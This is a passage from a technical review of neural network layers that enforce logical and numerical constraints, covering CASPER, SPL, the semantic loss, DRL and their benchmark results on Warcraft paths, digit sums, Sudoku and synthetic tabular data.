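No shape is both a circle and a square, so resolution produces "Colour is in {red, blue}, or Size is in {small}", which means nothing can be both yellow and big.

Comparing clauses in pairs is enough for yes-or-no labels. When labels can take more than two values, a larger group of clauses can conflict even if no pair does. For example, any two of the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} share a value, but no value belongs to all three. CASPER therefore adds a clause for every group of clauses whose sets have no value in common.

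The paper proves that this is enough to guarantee Y at least one permitted value. Suppose the earlier choices satisfy all the compiled clauses, but no value of Y works. Then the clauses that the earlier choices don't already satisfy must have sets of values for Y whose intersection is empty. Compilation would have added a clause requiring one of their other alternatives to hold. The earlier choices would violate that clause, which contradicts the assumption.

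Compilation happens only once, but the computation it requires can grow exponentially when the clauses link many variables. If the requirement has no solution, the compiler reports this.

#### Choosing the values

When it processes an input, CASPER follows the ordering forwards. At each variable, it uses the values already chosen to work out which values are feasible, meaning they can still lead to a permitted output. If the network's most probable value is feasible, the layer leaves that variable's probabilities unchanged. If not, it selects the feasible value with the highest probability.

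Suppose the network in the modified example scores yellow, big and triangle highest. The layer keeps yellow, which makes small the only feasible size, and then replaces triangle with circle because yellow requires it. If the layer had processed Size first, the result would have been a big square in red or blue. CASPER depends on the ordering in the same way as CCN+, and it makes the same predictions as CCN+ in all three traffic light cases above. CASPER finds the best available value at each step, but these choices don't always produce the most probable permitted output.

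Variables that don't depend on one another can be processed at the same time, which suits graphics processors.

#### Correcting the probabilities

The layer also has to adjust the probabilities so that the selected value comes out on top. Let ŷ be the network's probabilities for one variable, t the selected value, and ε a small margin. The rivals of t are all other values whose probability is at least ŷ(t) − ε. If there are m rivals, the new probability of t is

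z(t) = (ŷ(t) + the sum of the rivals' probabilities + mε) / (m + 1).

Each rival's probability becomes z(t) − ε, and the other probabilities stay the same. The total is still one, and the probability of t is now at least ε higher than every other.

In the earlier colour example, the probabilities are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), yellow is required and ε is 0.01. Only the second colour has a higher probability than yellow, so yellow's probability becomes (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405 and the corrected list is (0.405, 0.395, 0.2).

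This shortcut formula doesn't always give the nearest permitted list. For example, if the list is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the first value is required, both other values count as rivals, so the formula gives (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). The true projection is (0.355, 0.345, 0.3), which leaves the third value unchanged because lowering the second is enough. Konathala and colleagues prove that the shortcut always selects the same value as the exact projection, so the prediction doesn't change. They also add a training term that pulls the raw and corrected probabilities together, which reduces the discrepancy.

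The shortcut is faster because it requires only comparisons and sums, while the exact projection requires a sorting step or a solver. On a task with 256 digits, one pass through the training data took 62 seconds with the shortcut and 815 seconds with a version of CASPER that called a solver. With 1,024 digits, the solver version exceeded the time limit.

### Finding paths on Warcraft maps

The researchers tested CASPER on three tasks, with a time limit of five seconds per training example. In the first, a network is given a terrain map from the strategy game Warcraft II and has to predict the path from the top left to the bottom right with the lowest total. Each tile on the path adds between 0.8 (grass) and 9.2 (water) to the total. There were 10,000 training maps and 1,000 test maps at each of two sizes. A path is valid if it is connected and reaches the goal, and optimal if no valid path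 has a lower total.

All the methods used the same image network, ResNet-18. Besides CCN+, the competing exact methods were DeepProbLog, which combines networks with probabilistic logic programs, and SPL, which assigns probability only to permitted outputs. The approximate ones were Scallop, which uses only the most probable proofs, DeepSoftLog, which matches symbols approximately, and CTSketch, which compresses the rules into a smaller numerical form. The table gives percentages of test maps, averaged over five runs.

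| Method | 12 × 12: optimal | 12 × 12: valid | 30 × 30: optimal | 30 × 30: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 59.7 | 62.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepProbLog | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| SPL | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CCN+ | 74.2 | 100 | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop | 63.6 | 66.1 | timed out | timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 65.1 | 68.3 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
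| CTSketch | 60.4 | 62.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| CASPER | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 | 100 |

On the large maps, every path from CASPER was valid, while the other methods that finished produced valid paths at most 7% of the time. Only 12.1% of CASPER's paths were optimal, although 40.5% had a total weight no more than 10% above the minimum. The layer can keep the route connected, but finding a low-weight route still depends on the network's predictions from the image.

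The approximate methods' low validity rates are unsurprising, because none of them enforced the path rules at prediction time. Scallop and DeepSoftLog used the rules only in training and then predicted the most likely value for each part of the map, and CTSketch did not repair its paths. Comparing CASPER with CCN+ on the small maps is more informative, since both layers produced only valid paths. CASPER found more optimal paths and took 12 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 203 for CCN+.

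SPL timed out on the small maps, although its own paper reports results on maps of that size. This is probably because of how Konathala and colleagues described a path. They used a sequence of steps, which keeps CASPER's compilation manageable, and gave SPL the same formulation. SPL then needed a yes-or-no variable for every legal move at every step. A 12 by 12 map has only 264 pairs of neighbouring squares, but this formulation has 8,839 clauses, roughly one for each combination of step and square. Most of these combinations allow several moves, so there are tens of thousands of variables. SPL couldn't handle this formulation within the time limit, which doesn't contradict its earlier results.

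The comparison also leaves out systems that predict the cost of each tile and then run a standard shortest-path algorithm. Konathala and colleagues acknowledge that these are a strong alternative for this task, but excluded them because the experiment was about networks that predict the path itself.

### Adding handwritten digits

The second task was to add up handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The number of digits ranged from 2 to 1,024, and the training data included the correct value of every digit. In CASPER's version, the network predicts the digits and their total separately, and the layer makes them agree.

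With two digits, CASPER gave the correct total 95.9% of the time, slightly less often than CCN+ (97.4%), DeepProbLog (97.2%) and SPL (96.7%). Those three timed out with 16 or more digits, and Scallop and DeepSoftLog timed out with 64 or more. Only CASPER, CTSketch and A-NeSI, which trains a second network to approximate the logical reasoning, completed every size.

| Digits added | CASPER | CTSketch | A-NeSI |
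|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| 16 | 84.5 | 82.4 | 27.8 |
| 64 | 52.9 | 51.7 | 12.9 |
| 256 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| 1,024 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

These are percentages of correct totals. Accuracy falls steeply for every method because a single misread digit usually makes the total wrong. CASPER's lead over CTSketch at 64 and 1,024 digits is smaller than the variation between runs.

Among methods that enforce a general set of rules, CASPER is the only one whose guarantee scales to more than a thousand digits. The paper makes this claim about all methods, but CTSketch's answers also obey the sum rule in this experiment. CTSketch predicts only the digits and a program adds them up, so the total always matches them. When one output is a simple function of the others, computing it directly gives the same guarantee without a special output layer.

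A related task was to add two long numbers. With 15-digit numbers, CASPER was correct for 73.7% of pairs, behind DeepSoftLog (77.8%) and A-NeSI (76.9%). With 100 digits, DeepSoftLog was correct for 28.0% and CASPER for 13.8%. With 256 digits, DeepSoftLog timed out, CASPER was correct for 0.6%, and CTSketch was never correct. DeepSoftLog benefited from a hand-designed procedure that carries digits from one column to the next, though CASPER and CTSketch also worked column by column with a carry.

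### Sudoku and the limits of the guarantee

The third task used 10,000 Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, 500 of them for testing. One network reads the given digits and a second fills in the board. A third network blanks out cells that look unreliable, and a conventional logic program then completes the board. The researchers applied CASPER to the second network's output.

Sudoku requires each digit from 1 to 9 to appear once in every row, column and three-by-three box, a total of 27 groups of nine cells. Compiling the rules for the whole board was intractable because each cell shares a group with many others, so CASPER enforced the rule on each group separately.

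This version doesn't guarantee a valid board. Every cell belongs to a row, a column and a box, so a correction that removes a duplicate from a row can create one in a column. CASPER's theorem covers clauses that the layer compiles together, and here the layer compiles each group separately. A guarantee for the whole board would require compiling all 27 groups together, or some other step that checks them together.

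The layer still raised the share of completely correct boards at this stage to 66.0%, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch and 18.9% for A-NeSI. With a fine-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in place of the second network, CASPER reached 65.3%, and neither of the other methods exceeded 26%.

CASPER's advantage was much smaller after the logic program had completed the boards, because the program can repair many errors in the cells that the third network blanks out. With the original second network, 84.7% of the final boards were correct for CASPER and 81.0% for CTSketch. With the language model, the figures were 81.8% and 80.0%.

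## How can a network assign probability only to permitted outputs?

CCN+ and CASPER fix one label at a time, so their results depend on the variable ordering and can miss the most probable permitted output. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Semantic Probabilistic Layer (SPL), which compares whole outputs instead. It gives every forbidden output zero probability, distributes all the probability among the permitted outputs and returns the most probable one.

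### Dividing by the permitted total

Let q(y | x) be the probability that the network gives to the whole output y for an input x. For labels, y is a combination of present and absent labels. Let c(x, y) be 1 if y meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. SPL multiplies the two and divides by the total:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of q(y | x) · c(x, y) over all possible y. In other words, p is the network's distribution conditioned on the requirement being met. Because c also takes x, the requirement can depend on the input.

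The simplest q treats the labels as independent and multiplies one factor per label, the score if the label is present and one minus the score if it is absent. With the traffic-light scores (TrafficLight 0.4, Red 0.7 and Green 0.6), the four permitted outputs have these weights:

| Permitted output | Weight | Probability after SPL |
|---|---|---|
| no label | 0.072 | 0.237 |
| TrafficLight | 0.048 | 0.158 |
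| TrafficLight and Red | 0.112 | 0.368 |
| TrafficLight and Green | 0.072 | 0.237 |

The permitted weights add up to Z = 0.304. The other 0.696 belongs to forbidden combinations, including the one the network weights highest, Red and Green without TrafficLight (0.252). SPL returns TrafficLight and Red, and doesn't need a variable ordering.

The division works only if Z is above zero. Scores strictly between 0 and 1 ensure this, because every combination then has some weight.

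Training minimises −ln p for the correct output, which equals −ln q + ln Z, where q is the weight the network gives that output and Z is the total weight of all permitted outputs. The loss falls when the correct output gains weight relative to the other permitted outputs. Z doesn't include forbidden outputs, so the network doesn't have to learn to avoid them. A correct output that broke the requirement would have zero probability and an infinite loss, so the training data must satisfy the requirement.

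### The most probable output and thresholded marginals

A label's marginal probability is the total probability of all outputs that contain it. In the table, the marginals are 0.763 for TrafficLight, 0.368 for Red and 0.237 for Green. Thresholding them at 0.5 predicts TrafficLight alone, the least probable of the four permitted outputs.

Thresholding can also break a requirement. Suppose exactly one of three labels must be present and all three are equally probable. Each label's marginal probability is 1/3, so a threshold of 0.5 selects none of them and a threshold of 0.3 selects all three. Because the marginals are equal, no threshold selects exactly one.

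The same thing happens in the traffic light example if every light must show a colour. That rule forbids TrafficLight alone, and the marginals become 0.719, 0.438 and 0.281. Thresholding them at 0.5 still predicts TrafficLight alone.

Thresholding the marginals at 0.5 cannot break the original three rules, except in exact ties. Each rule is a clause with two alternatives, such as "not Red, or not Green". The two alternatives never fail together, so their probabilities of failing add up to at most one and can't both be above 0.5. The colour rule has three alternatives ("not TrafficLight, or Red, or Green"), and all three can have failure probabilities above 0.5. SPL's guarantee therefore applies to the most probable whole output but not, in general, to thresholded marginals.

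If the probabilities are accurate, the most probable output has the best chance of being entirely correct, while thresholding each label's marginal probability at 0.5 gives the fewest wrong labels on average.

### Computing the total with circuits

The requirements of the ROAD-R driving dataset permit almost five million label combinations, so adding up their weights one by one for every prediction would be slow. SPL uses circuits, which are graphs of sums and products that reuse intermediate results. Write T for TrafficLight, R for Red and G for Green, each equal to 1 if the label is present and 0 if it is absent, with ¬ for the opposite. The traffic-light rules become

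T × (¬R × ¬G + R × ¬G + ¬R × G) + ¬T × ¬R × ¬G.

This is a constraint circuit. It gives 1 for the four permitted combinations and 0 for the others. Replacing each symbol with the network's probability gives

0.4 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.304,

which is Z. A probabilistic circuit, which represents q, has the same kind of structure, but the network supplies its input probabilities and the weights on its sums.

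To compute Z in a single pass, a circuit must be decomposable and smooth. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of each product depend on different labels. The total of a product over all combinations is then the product of separate, smaller totals. A circuit is smooth if the inputs of each sum depend on the same labels, so that every branch counts the same set of combinations and the totals can be added.

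Finding the most probable output requires a third property, determinism, which means that for any complete output, at most one input of each sum is non-zero. In the example, the light is either present or absent, and only one of the three colour terms can apply. Determinism lets the layer replace each sum with a maximum. The first branch then gives 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112 and the second gives 0.072. Following the larger values back through the circuit gives TrafficLight and Red.

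The two circuits are compatible if, wherever they handle the same group of labels, their products split the group in the same way. Multiplying q and c then gives one circuit that is still decomposable. Ahmed and colleagues prove that computing p with compatible circuits takes time at most proportional to the product of the two circuit sizes. The same bound applies to finding the most probable output if both circuits are also deterministic. The product circuit is usually smaller than the bound suggests, but the constraint circuit itself can be exponentially large.

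According to *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), the structural constraints that keep inference tractable also limit the choice of network structures.

q can capture correlations between labels if it is a weighted mixture of several models, each with independent labels. Such a mixture is compatible with any smooth, decomposable constraint circuit, but it isn't deterministic, because several models can give weight to the same output. The researchers still replace sums with maxima, which is fast but approximate. For example, if output A gets 0.2 from each of two models and output B gets 0.3 from one, taking the maximum selects B, although A has the higher total of 0.4. The result still meets the requirement, because forbidden outputs have no weight in any branch.

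### Using a single circuit

SPL can also work with the constraint circuit alone. The network sets weights on the circuit's sums, and the weights on each sum add up to one. In the traffic-light circuit, the network would divide the probability between "light" and "no light", and then among the three colour terms. Weights of 0.763 and 0.237 for the first split, and 0.207, 0.483 and 0.310 for the second, reproduce the distribution in the table. The layer no longer has to multiply two circuits or divide by a total.

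The disadvantage is that the requirement determines the number of weights, and so how many distributions the layer can represent. Ahmed and colleagues add weights by mixing several copies of the circuit or duplicating its sums. This removes determinism, so the search for the most probable output becomes approximate again. The network must also produce a weight for every connection, which can slow training. For large circuits, the researchers recommend the two-circuit version.

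### The semantic loss

The semantic loss, introduced in 2018, uses the same total Z in a soft penalty, usually −ln Z. When the labels are independent, Z is the probability that the network's output meets the requirement. The penalty is 1.19 in the traffic-light example and falls to zero as the network stops assigning probability to forbidden outputs.

Like other soft penalties, and unlike SPL, the semantic loss doesn't guarantee that outputs meet the requirement. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, point out that this can be useful when the rules are imprecise, because a small weight on the penalty leaves room for exceptions.

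### Experiments on paths and preferences

Ahmed and colleagues compared networks that used SPL with the same networks without it. They also compared SPL with the semantic loss and, in two tasks, with a version of that loss that adds an entropy term. In the first task, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4 by 4 grid from which the researchers had removed a third of the connections. The dataset had 1,600 examples, including those for validation and testing. The constraint circuit also took the grid as input, so a permitted path could use only the remaining connections.

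The second task used 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi. Given a person's order for six types, the network had to predict the order of the other four. The third task was to find the path with the lowest total weight on 12 by 12 Warcraft maps, the kind used to test CASPER. The table shows percentages. Per-label accuracy is the share of individual yes-or-no labels that are correct.

| Task and method | Exact match | Per-label accuracy | Requirement met |
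|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths: plain network | 5.6 | 85.9 | 7.0 |
| Grid paths: semantic loss | 28.5 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Grid paths: semantic loss with entropy | 30.1 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Grid paths: SPL | 37.6 | 88.5 | 100 |
| Sushi: plain network | 1.0 | 75.8 | 2.7 |
| Sushi: semantic loss | 15.0 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| Sushi: semantic loss with entropy | 18.2 | 71.5 | 96.0 |
| Sushi: SPL | 20.8 | 72.4 | 100 |
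| Warcraft: plain network | 55.0 | 97.7 | 56.9 |
| Warcraft: semantic loss | 59.4 | 97.7 | 61.2 |
| Warcraft: SPL | 78.2 | 96.3 | 100 |

SPL had the highest exact match in all three tasks. The plain network did especially badly on sushi, where most of its outputs weren't orders at all. It was right 1.0% of the time, while picking at random from the 24 possible orders of four items would be right 4.2% of the time.

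On the Warcraft maps, SPL raised exact match by 23 percentage points but lowered per-label accuracy by 1.4 points. The labels are the 264 connections between neighbouring squares, and a direct path uses only 22 of them. A predicted path with one missing connection is useless, but 99.6% of its labels are still correct. SPL's mistakes are complete routes, which can differ from the correct one in many connections. These routes usually had costs close to the minimum.

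To keep the circuit manageable, the team permitted only Warcraft paths shorter than 29, a limit taken from the training data. SPL could therefore never return a valid path of length 29 or more, even if it was the best one on a new map.

### Comparison with C-HMCNN on hierarchies

Ahmed and colleagues also tested the single-circuit version on 12 of the datasets used for C-HMCNN, the network with the maximum layer for class hierarchies. Both methods guarantee that outputs obey the hierarchy, so the comparison shows how their accuracy differs.

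Over ten runs, SPL had a significantly higher exact match on 11 datasets and nearly tied on the twelfth (1.92% against 1.97%). The largest gain was on microalgae images, from 48.2% to 58.7%. On the two sets of medical images, exact match rose from 79.8% to 86.1% and from 76.5% to 81.1%. On gene functions, the gains were at most 2.7 percentage points and the best result was only 8.0%.

Per-label accuracy was slightly lower with SPL on 11 of the 12 datasets, as you would expect from a layer that selects the most probable whole output. The choice of measure favours SPL, since the comparison omits the precision-recall measure used in the original C-HMCNN evaluation.

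A newer study by Lazzari and colleagues also found that SPL improves exact match. They generated an artificial ontology, a formal description of classes and the relations allowed between them, and trained networks to classify two individuals and identify the relations between them. SPL raised exact match on all four datasets, each with 1,000 training and 500 test examples. On one dataset it rose from 30.6% to 50.0%, and on another from 6.1% to 25.6%.

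With the semantic loss, at least 97.8% of predictions were consistent with the ontology, but exact match stayed within two percentage points of the plain network's. When the classes of the two individuals were already known and the network predicted only the relations, the semantic loss no longer clearly improved consistency. The plain network's consistency figures in the first experiment may be unreliable, because on two datasets they are lower than its exact match, which is impossible if all the correct answers are consistent.

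### Faster and partial circuits

Circuits are hard to run efficiently on graphics processors, which work best when they perform the same operation on many numbers at once. The usual software evaluates a circuit one unit at a time. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) arranges the units in layers, each depending only on the one before, so that a processor can compute all the units of a layer in parallel. It also merges identical parts of the circuit.

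For 12 by 12 Warcraft maps, the circuit had 1.1 million units, which KLay arranged in 84 layers. One forward and backward pass for 128 examples took 18.9 seconds with the usual method on a graphics processor and 1.6 milliseconds with KLay. The neural network itself took 2.8 milliseconds. On a circuit for a class hierarchy, KLay reduced the time from 176 milliseconds to 1 millisecond.

These circuits have no weights on their sums, so the speedups apply directly to the semantic loss and to the total Z for independent labels. Maene and colleagues note that circuits with many weights need other techniques. The results qualify an objection by Konathala and colleagues, who attribute SPL's poor scaling partly to renormalising for every input. That step can be fast once a circuit exists, but building the circuit remains the harder problem, and KLay doesn't address it.

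If building the whole circuit takes too long, a program can stop early. In AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen describe a method that produces two partial circuits. One covers some of the permitted outputs and gives a lower bound on Z, and the other uses the forbidden outputs found so far to give an upper bound. Earlier methods used only the lower bound, whose gradients can point in the wrong direction. Using both bounds limits the error, although the combined gradient can still be wrong. The researchers tested the method on Bayesian networks, a type of probability model, but not yet on a full system with a neural network. An SPL built from the lower-bound circuit would still guarantee the requirement, but it could never return the permitted outputs that the circuit leaves out.

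### The limits of independent labels

Many methods assume that the labels are independent given the input. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) shows that this assumption biases the semantic loss towards overconfident predictions. Suppose a network predicts from an image that a red light is on with probability r and a green light with probability g, and the rule is that the two are never on together. The probability of meeting the rule is 1 − rg, which is one only if r or g is zero. The loss therefore pushes the network to give one light a probability of zero, even if the image gives no reason to choose that light over the other. The network can't assign a probability of one half to each colour and still meet the rule with certainty.

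SPL avoids this problem in the example because it conditions on the rule. With r = g = 0.5, each of the three permitted outputs has probability 1/3. With r = g = 0.99, "red only" and "green only" each have probability just under 1/2. But conditioning creates dependence only between labels that the requirement connects. Representing other correlations requires a richer q, such as a mixture.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute the criticism of the semantic loss, arguing that the false certainty comes from training only on examples that obey the rule. In their experiment, images of handwritten ones and zeros stood for lights that were on or off, and the training labels recorded only whether each pair obeyed the rule. A model with independent labels learned to recognise the individual digits when the training data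 included both pairs that obeyed the rule and pairs that broke it. Without the rule-breaking pairs, it predicted that both lights were off for every image.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that this task reveals the answer, because a pair can break the rule only if both digits are ones. In their task, the training labels recorded only whether the two digits differed, so a network that swaps zeros and ones still fits the labels perfectly. All 20 networks with independent labels learned to tell whether the digits differed, but 11 of them swapped zeros and ones with high confidence.

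Given such data, a network should assign equal probability to "0 and 1" and "1 and 0" when the digits differ. Independent labels can't do this, since probabilities of one half for each digit also give weight to "0 and 0" and "1 and 1". A network that predicted the pair jointly, with a suitable loss, came much closer, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 55.0 for independent labels. On the earlier traffic-light task, however, the joint network identified the digits correctly only 76% of the time, while the independent one reached 99.9%. Dropping independence therefore isn't enough without a suitable network design.

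*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) treats independence as a modelling choice, so these results apply only to systems that assume independence. A mixture is one alternative. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) presents another, in which the network fills in the labels over several steps. The labels are independent within a step, but each step depends on the earlier choices, so the final labels can depend on one another. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), this method is calibrated at least as well as an ensemble of independent models and requires training only one model.

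## How are linear inequalities and either-or conditions on numbers enforced?

Many networks output numbers rather than labels. For example, a hospital that can't share its patients' records might train a generative model on them and release synthetic records instead. Each record is a row of numbers, and the values in some columns limit those in others. For instance, a patient's highest haemoglobin level on a given day can't be below the lowest.

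Generative models often break even rules like this. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) trained five models on intensive-care records subject to several such rules. For four of the models, over 95% of the synthetic records broke at least one rule, and for the fifth, 78% did.

### Bounds for one number at a time

The team's layer accepts linear inequalities, which have the form

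w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b ≥ 0,

where the x's are the columns of a record and the w's and b are fixed numbers. The haemoglobin rule becomes maximum − minimum ≥ 0. An equation counts as two opposite inequalities.

Like CCN+ and CASPER, the layer follows an ordering of the variables. When it reaches a column, it inserts the values it has already fixed into the inequalities, which give lower and upper bounds for the new value. If l is the highest lower bound and u the lowest upper bound, the layer replaces the raw value x with min(max(x, l), u). Suppose the model generates a minimum of 14 and a maximum of 11. The layer raises the maximum to 14 if the minimum comes first in the ordering, and otherwise lowers the minimum to 11.

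The layer must not accept a value that leaves a later column with no valid value. In an example from the paper, x₁ must be at least x₂, and x₂ must be above 5. Neither rule limits x₁ on its own, so a layer that sets x₁ first could accept 3. Then x₂ would have to be both at most 3 and above 5.

Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a standard way to remove a variable from a system of linear inequalities, finds the missing rule. It pairs every lower bound on the variable with every upper bound and requires that the lower not exceed the upper. Here x₂ has the lower bound 5 and the upper bound x₁, so x₁ must be above 5. If the remaining variables satisfy the new inequalities, a valid value exists for the removed one, because none of its lower bounds exceeds any of its upper bounds. The compiler eliminates the last column in the ordering, then the one before it, and so on. If both raw values are 3, the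 layer now returns 5.1 for each, using a margin of 0.1 because the inequality is strict.

In the software, the margin is the smallest positive number the computer can represent. Taken literally, that is too small to enforce a strict inequality, since adding it to 5 gives exactly 5 in ordinary computer arithmetic. The margin has to match the precision of the numbers.

Pairing the bounds can also produce many inequalities. Ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds give 100. In the worst case, when the rules share many columns, the total grows exponentially, but Stoian and colleagues didn't encounter this on six datasets with 4 to 31 rules each.

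The correction is minimal in a fairly weak sense. Apart from the small margins, no other permitted record is at least as close to the raw one in every column. For the raw pair 14 and 11, both results above meet this condition, as does 12.5 and 12.5, the nearest permitted pair in straight-line distance. The column order determines which columns stay closest to their raw values, so the team tried starting with the columns that the model reproduces best.

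### What the linear layer does for synthetic data

The layer removed every violation in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. To test whether the records also became more useful, the researchers trained standard classifiers on synthetic data and measured their performance on real data with the F1-score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Averaged over the five classification datasets, training with the layer raised F1 by 0.065, 0.045, 0.020 and 0.010 for four of the generative models and lowered it by 0.001 for the fifth.

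Adding the layer only after training still guarantees compliance, and it changed F1 by between −0.5 and +0.4 points. Most of the gain in usefulness came from training with the layer.

Trained classifiers could still distinguish the compliant synthetic records from real ones, with average F1-scores of 0.868 to 0.925, only slightly lower than without the layer.

### Permitted sets with gaps

Linear inequalities define a convex set, so any point on the line between two permitted records is also permitted. Rules containing "if" or "or" can define sets that are not convex. For example, in a dataset of house sales, if a house is in one of two zip codes, it costs more than $400,000. In a dataset on cervical cancer, if someone smokes more than zero packs of cigarettes a day, the column for smokers must contain a 1.

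*Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) introduces the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL) for such rules. DRL accepts any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", so the permitted set can have holes or consist of separate pieces. The rules are written as clauses, as in CCN+, but the alternatives in each clause are inequalities.

The paper's main example has five columns. The value of x₅ must be at least x₁ and at most x₄, and if it exceeds x₂, it must be at least x₃. As clauses:

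- x₅ ≥ x₁
- x₅ ≤ x₄
- x₅ ≤ x₂, or x₅ ≥ x₃

Suppose x₁ to x₄ are 1, 3, 6 and 8. Then x₅ can lie between 1 and 3 or between 6 and 8. DRL leaves values in those two intervals unchanged and moves any other value to the nearest endpoint. A raw 4 becomes 3, a raw 5 becomes 6 and a raw 9 becomes 8. A raw 4.5 is equally far from 3 and 6, so DRL moves it to the higher value, 6.

### The conditions that elimination uncovers

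Not every choice of x₁ to x₄ leaves a value for x₅. To find the conditions they must meet, DRL combines Fourier–Motzkin elimination with the resolution step that CCN+ uses for labels. From

(x ≥ a, or φ) and (x ≤ b, or φ′),

it follows that

(a ≤ b, or φ, or φ′),

where φ and φ′ stand for the other alternatives in the two clauses. Eliminating x₅ from the example takes three steps:

1. x₅ ≥ x₁ and x₅ ≤ x₄ give x₁ ≤ x₄.
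2. x₅ ≥ x₁ and the either-or clause give "x₁ ≤ x₂, or x₅ ≥ x₃".
3. That result and x₅ ≤ x₄ give "x₁ ≤ x₂, or x₃ ≤ x₄".

So x₁ must not exceed x₄, and either x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₄ ≥ x₃ must hold. If neither did, the whole interval from x₁ to x₄ would lie inside the gap between x₂ and x₃.

With several gaps, comparing clauses in pairs isn't enough. Suppose x must lie between 3 and 6, and the rules also exclude values between 2 and 5 and between 4 and 7. Either gap alone would leave some values, but together they cover the whole interval. DRL detects this by applying the either-or clauses one after another. The first gap raises the lower bound from 3 to 5, and the second raises it to 7, which is above the upper bound of 6.

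The layer then processes the values in each record in the chosen order. Suppose x₁ to x₅ are 4, 3, 6, 5 and 4.5. DRL keeps the first three values. Because x₁ is greater than x₂, x₄ has to be at least x₃, so it rises from 5 to 6. The only value x₅ can then take is 6, so it rises from 4.5 to 6.

Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that DRL's output always meets the requirement, provided the requirement has a solution. They also prove that the correction is minimal relative to the column ordering, meaning that each column's final value is as close to its raw value as any permitted record allows, given the final values of the earlier columns.

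However, the whole record may not be the nearest permitted one. In this example, DRL changed x₄ by 1 and x₅ by 1.5, but lowering x₃ from 6 to 4.5 would have met the requirement with a single change of 1.5. Finding the nearest permitted record requires a layer that adjusts all the columns together.

### DRL on five generative models

The researchers tested DRL with the five models from the earlier study. WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN each train a generator against a second network that scores its records. TVAE learns to compress records and reconstruct them, and GOGGLE learns which columns depend on one another. The five datasets covered phishing websites, cervical cancer, personal loans, credit lines and house sales, and each had 12 to 18 rules.

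Without a layer, more than half of the records broke a rule in 13 of the 25 model-dataset combinations, and every record did in five of them. The table gives the lowest and highest violation rates among the five models, and the median change in F1 when they trained with DRL.

| Dataset | No layer | Linear layer | DRL | Median F1 gain with DRL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 7.3–22.8% | 3.6–8.9% | 0% | 2.5 |
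| Cervical cancer | 16.9–78.5% | 8.4–55.7% | 0% | 14.2 |
| Personal loans | 7.1–70.4% | 2.6–81.9% | 0% | 4.1 |
| Credit lines | 44.9–80.6% | 0–26.6% | 0% | 3.5 |
| House sales | 100% | 2.6–100% | 0% | – |

The five cases in which every record failed all came from the house data, probably because an equation appears there as two opposite inequalities. A generated number will almost always land slightly above or below the exact value and so break one of the two, which would explain why each record broke half of the dataset's linear inequalities on average. The linear layer brought the failure rate on this dataset below 25% for four of the five models. When only the either-or rules are counted, more than half of the unconstrained records failed in six of the 25 combinations rather than 13.

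The linear layer can't guarantee the either-or rules, and training with it sometimes led to more violations. For GOGGLE on the loan data, the violation rate rose from 70.4% to 81.9%.

DRL improved F1 in 19 of the 20 classification settings. The median gain across all 20 was 3.8 points, compared with the paper's headline figure of 21.4. On AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, the median gain was under one point.

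The three largest gains in F1 came from the cervical cancer data, which has only 835 samples, according to Stoian's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Knowledge-Refined Deep Neural Networks for Real-World Applications*. The largest gain also varied widely between runs. GOGGLE's F1 rose from 0.039 to 0.253, with a standard deviation of 0.144.

The comparison slightly favours DRL in one respect, because the researchers trained three versions of each DRL model with different orderings and kept the best, while the unconstrained models had no ordering to choose. But they tuned the other training settings only for the unconstrained models.

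The house data have no F1-score because the task is to predict a price. DRL reduced the average error for all five models, but by at most $15 out of about $547,650. Training on real data gave almost the same error, so this test is weak evidence about the quality of synthetic records.

Discarding records that broke a rule was a poor substitute. It lowered F1 in 17 of the 20 classification settings, probably because it removed some kinds of record more often than others and so distorted the data. On the house data, it failed to produce 1,000 records within 24 hours, while models with DRL needed less than a fifth of a second.

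The main advantage of the either-or layer over the linear layer is that it can guarantee a wider range of conditions. Stoian and Giunchiglia found a statistically significant difference between the two layers in F1, but not in weighted F1 or AUC. Stoian's thesis, which repeats the comparison with the same scores, reports no significant difference on any of the three measures.

### PiShield

PiShield, the software package that builds a layer from a file of requirements, includes both layers. Stoian says it currently contains the linear layer, DRL, CCN+ and a soft penalty for logical rules. The penalty doesn't guarantee compliance and is for cases where changing the network's structure isn't feasible.

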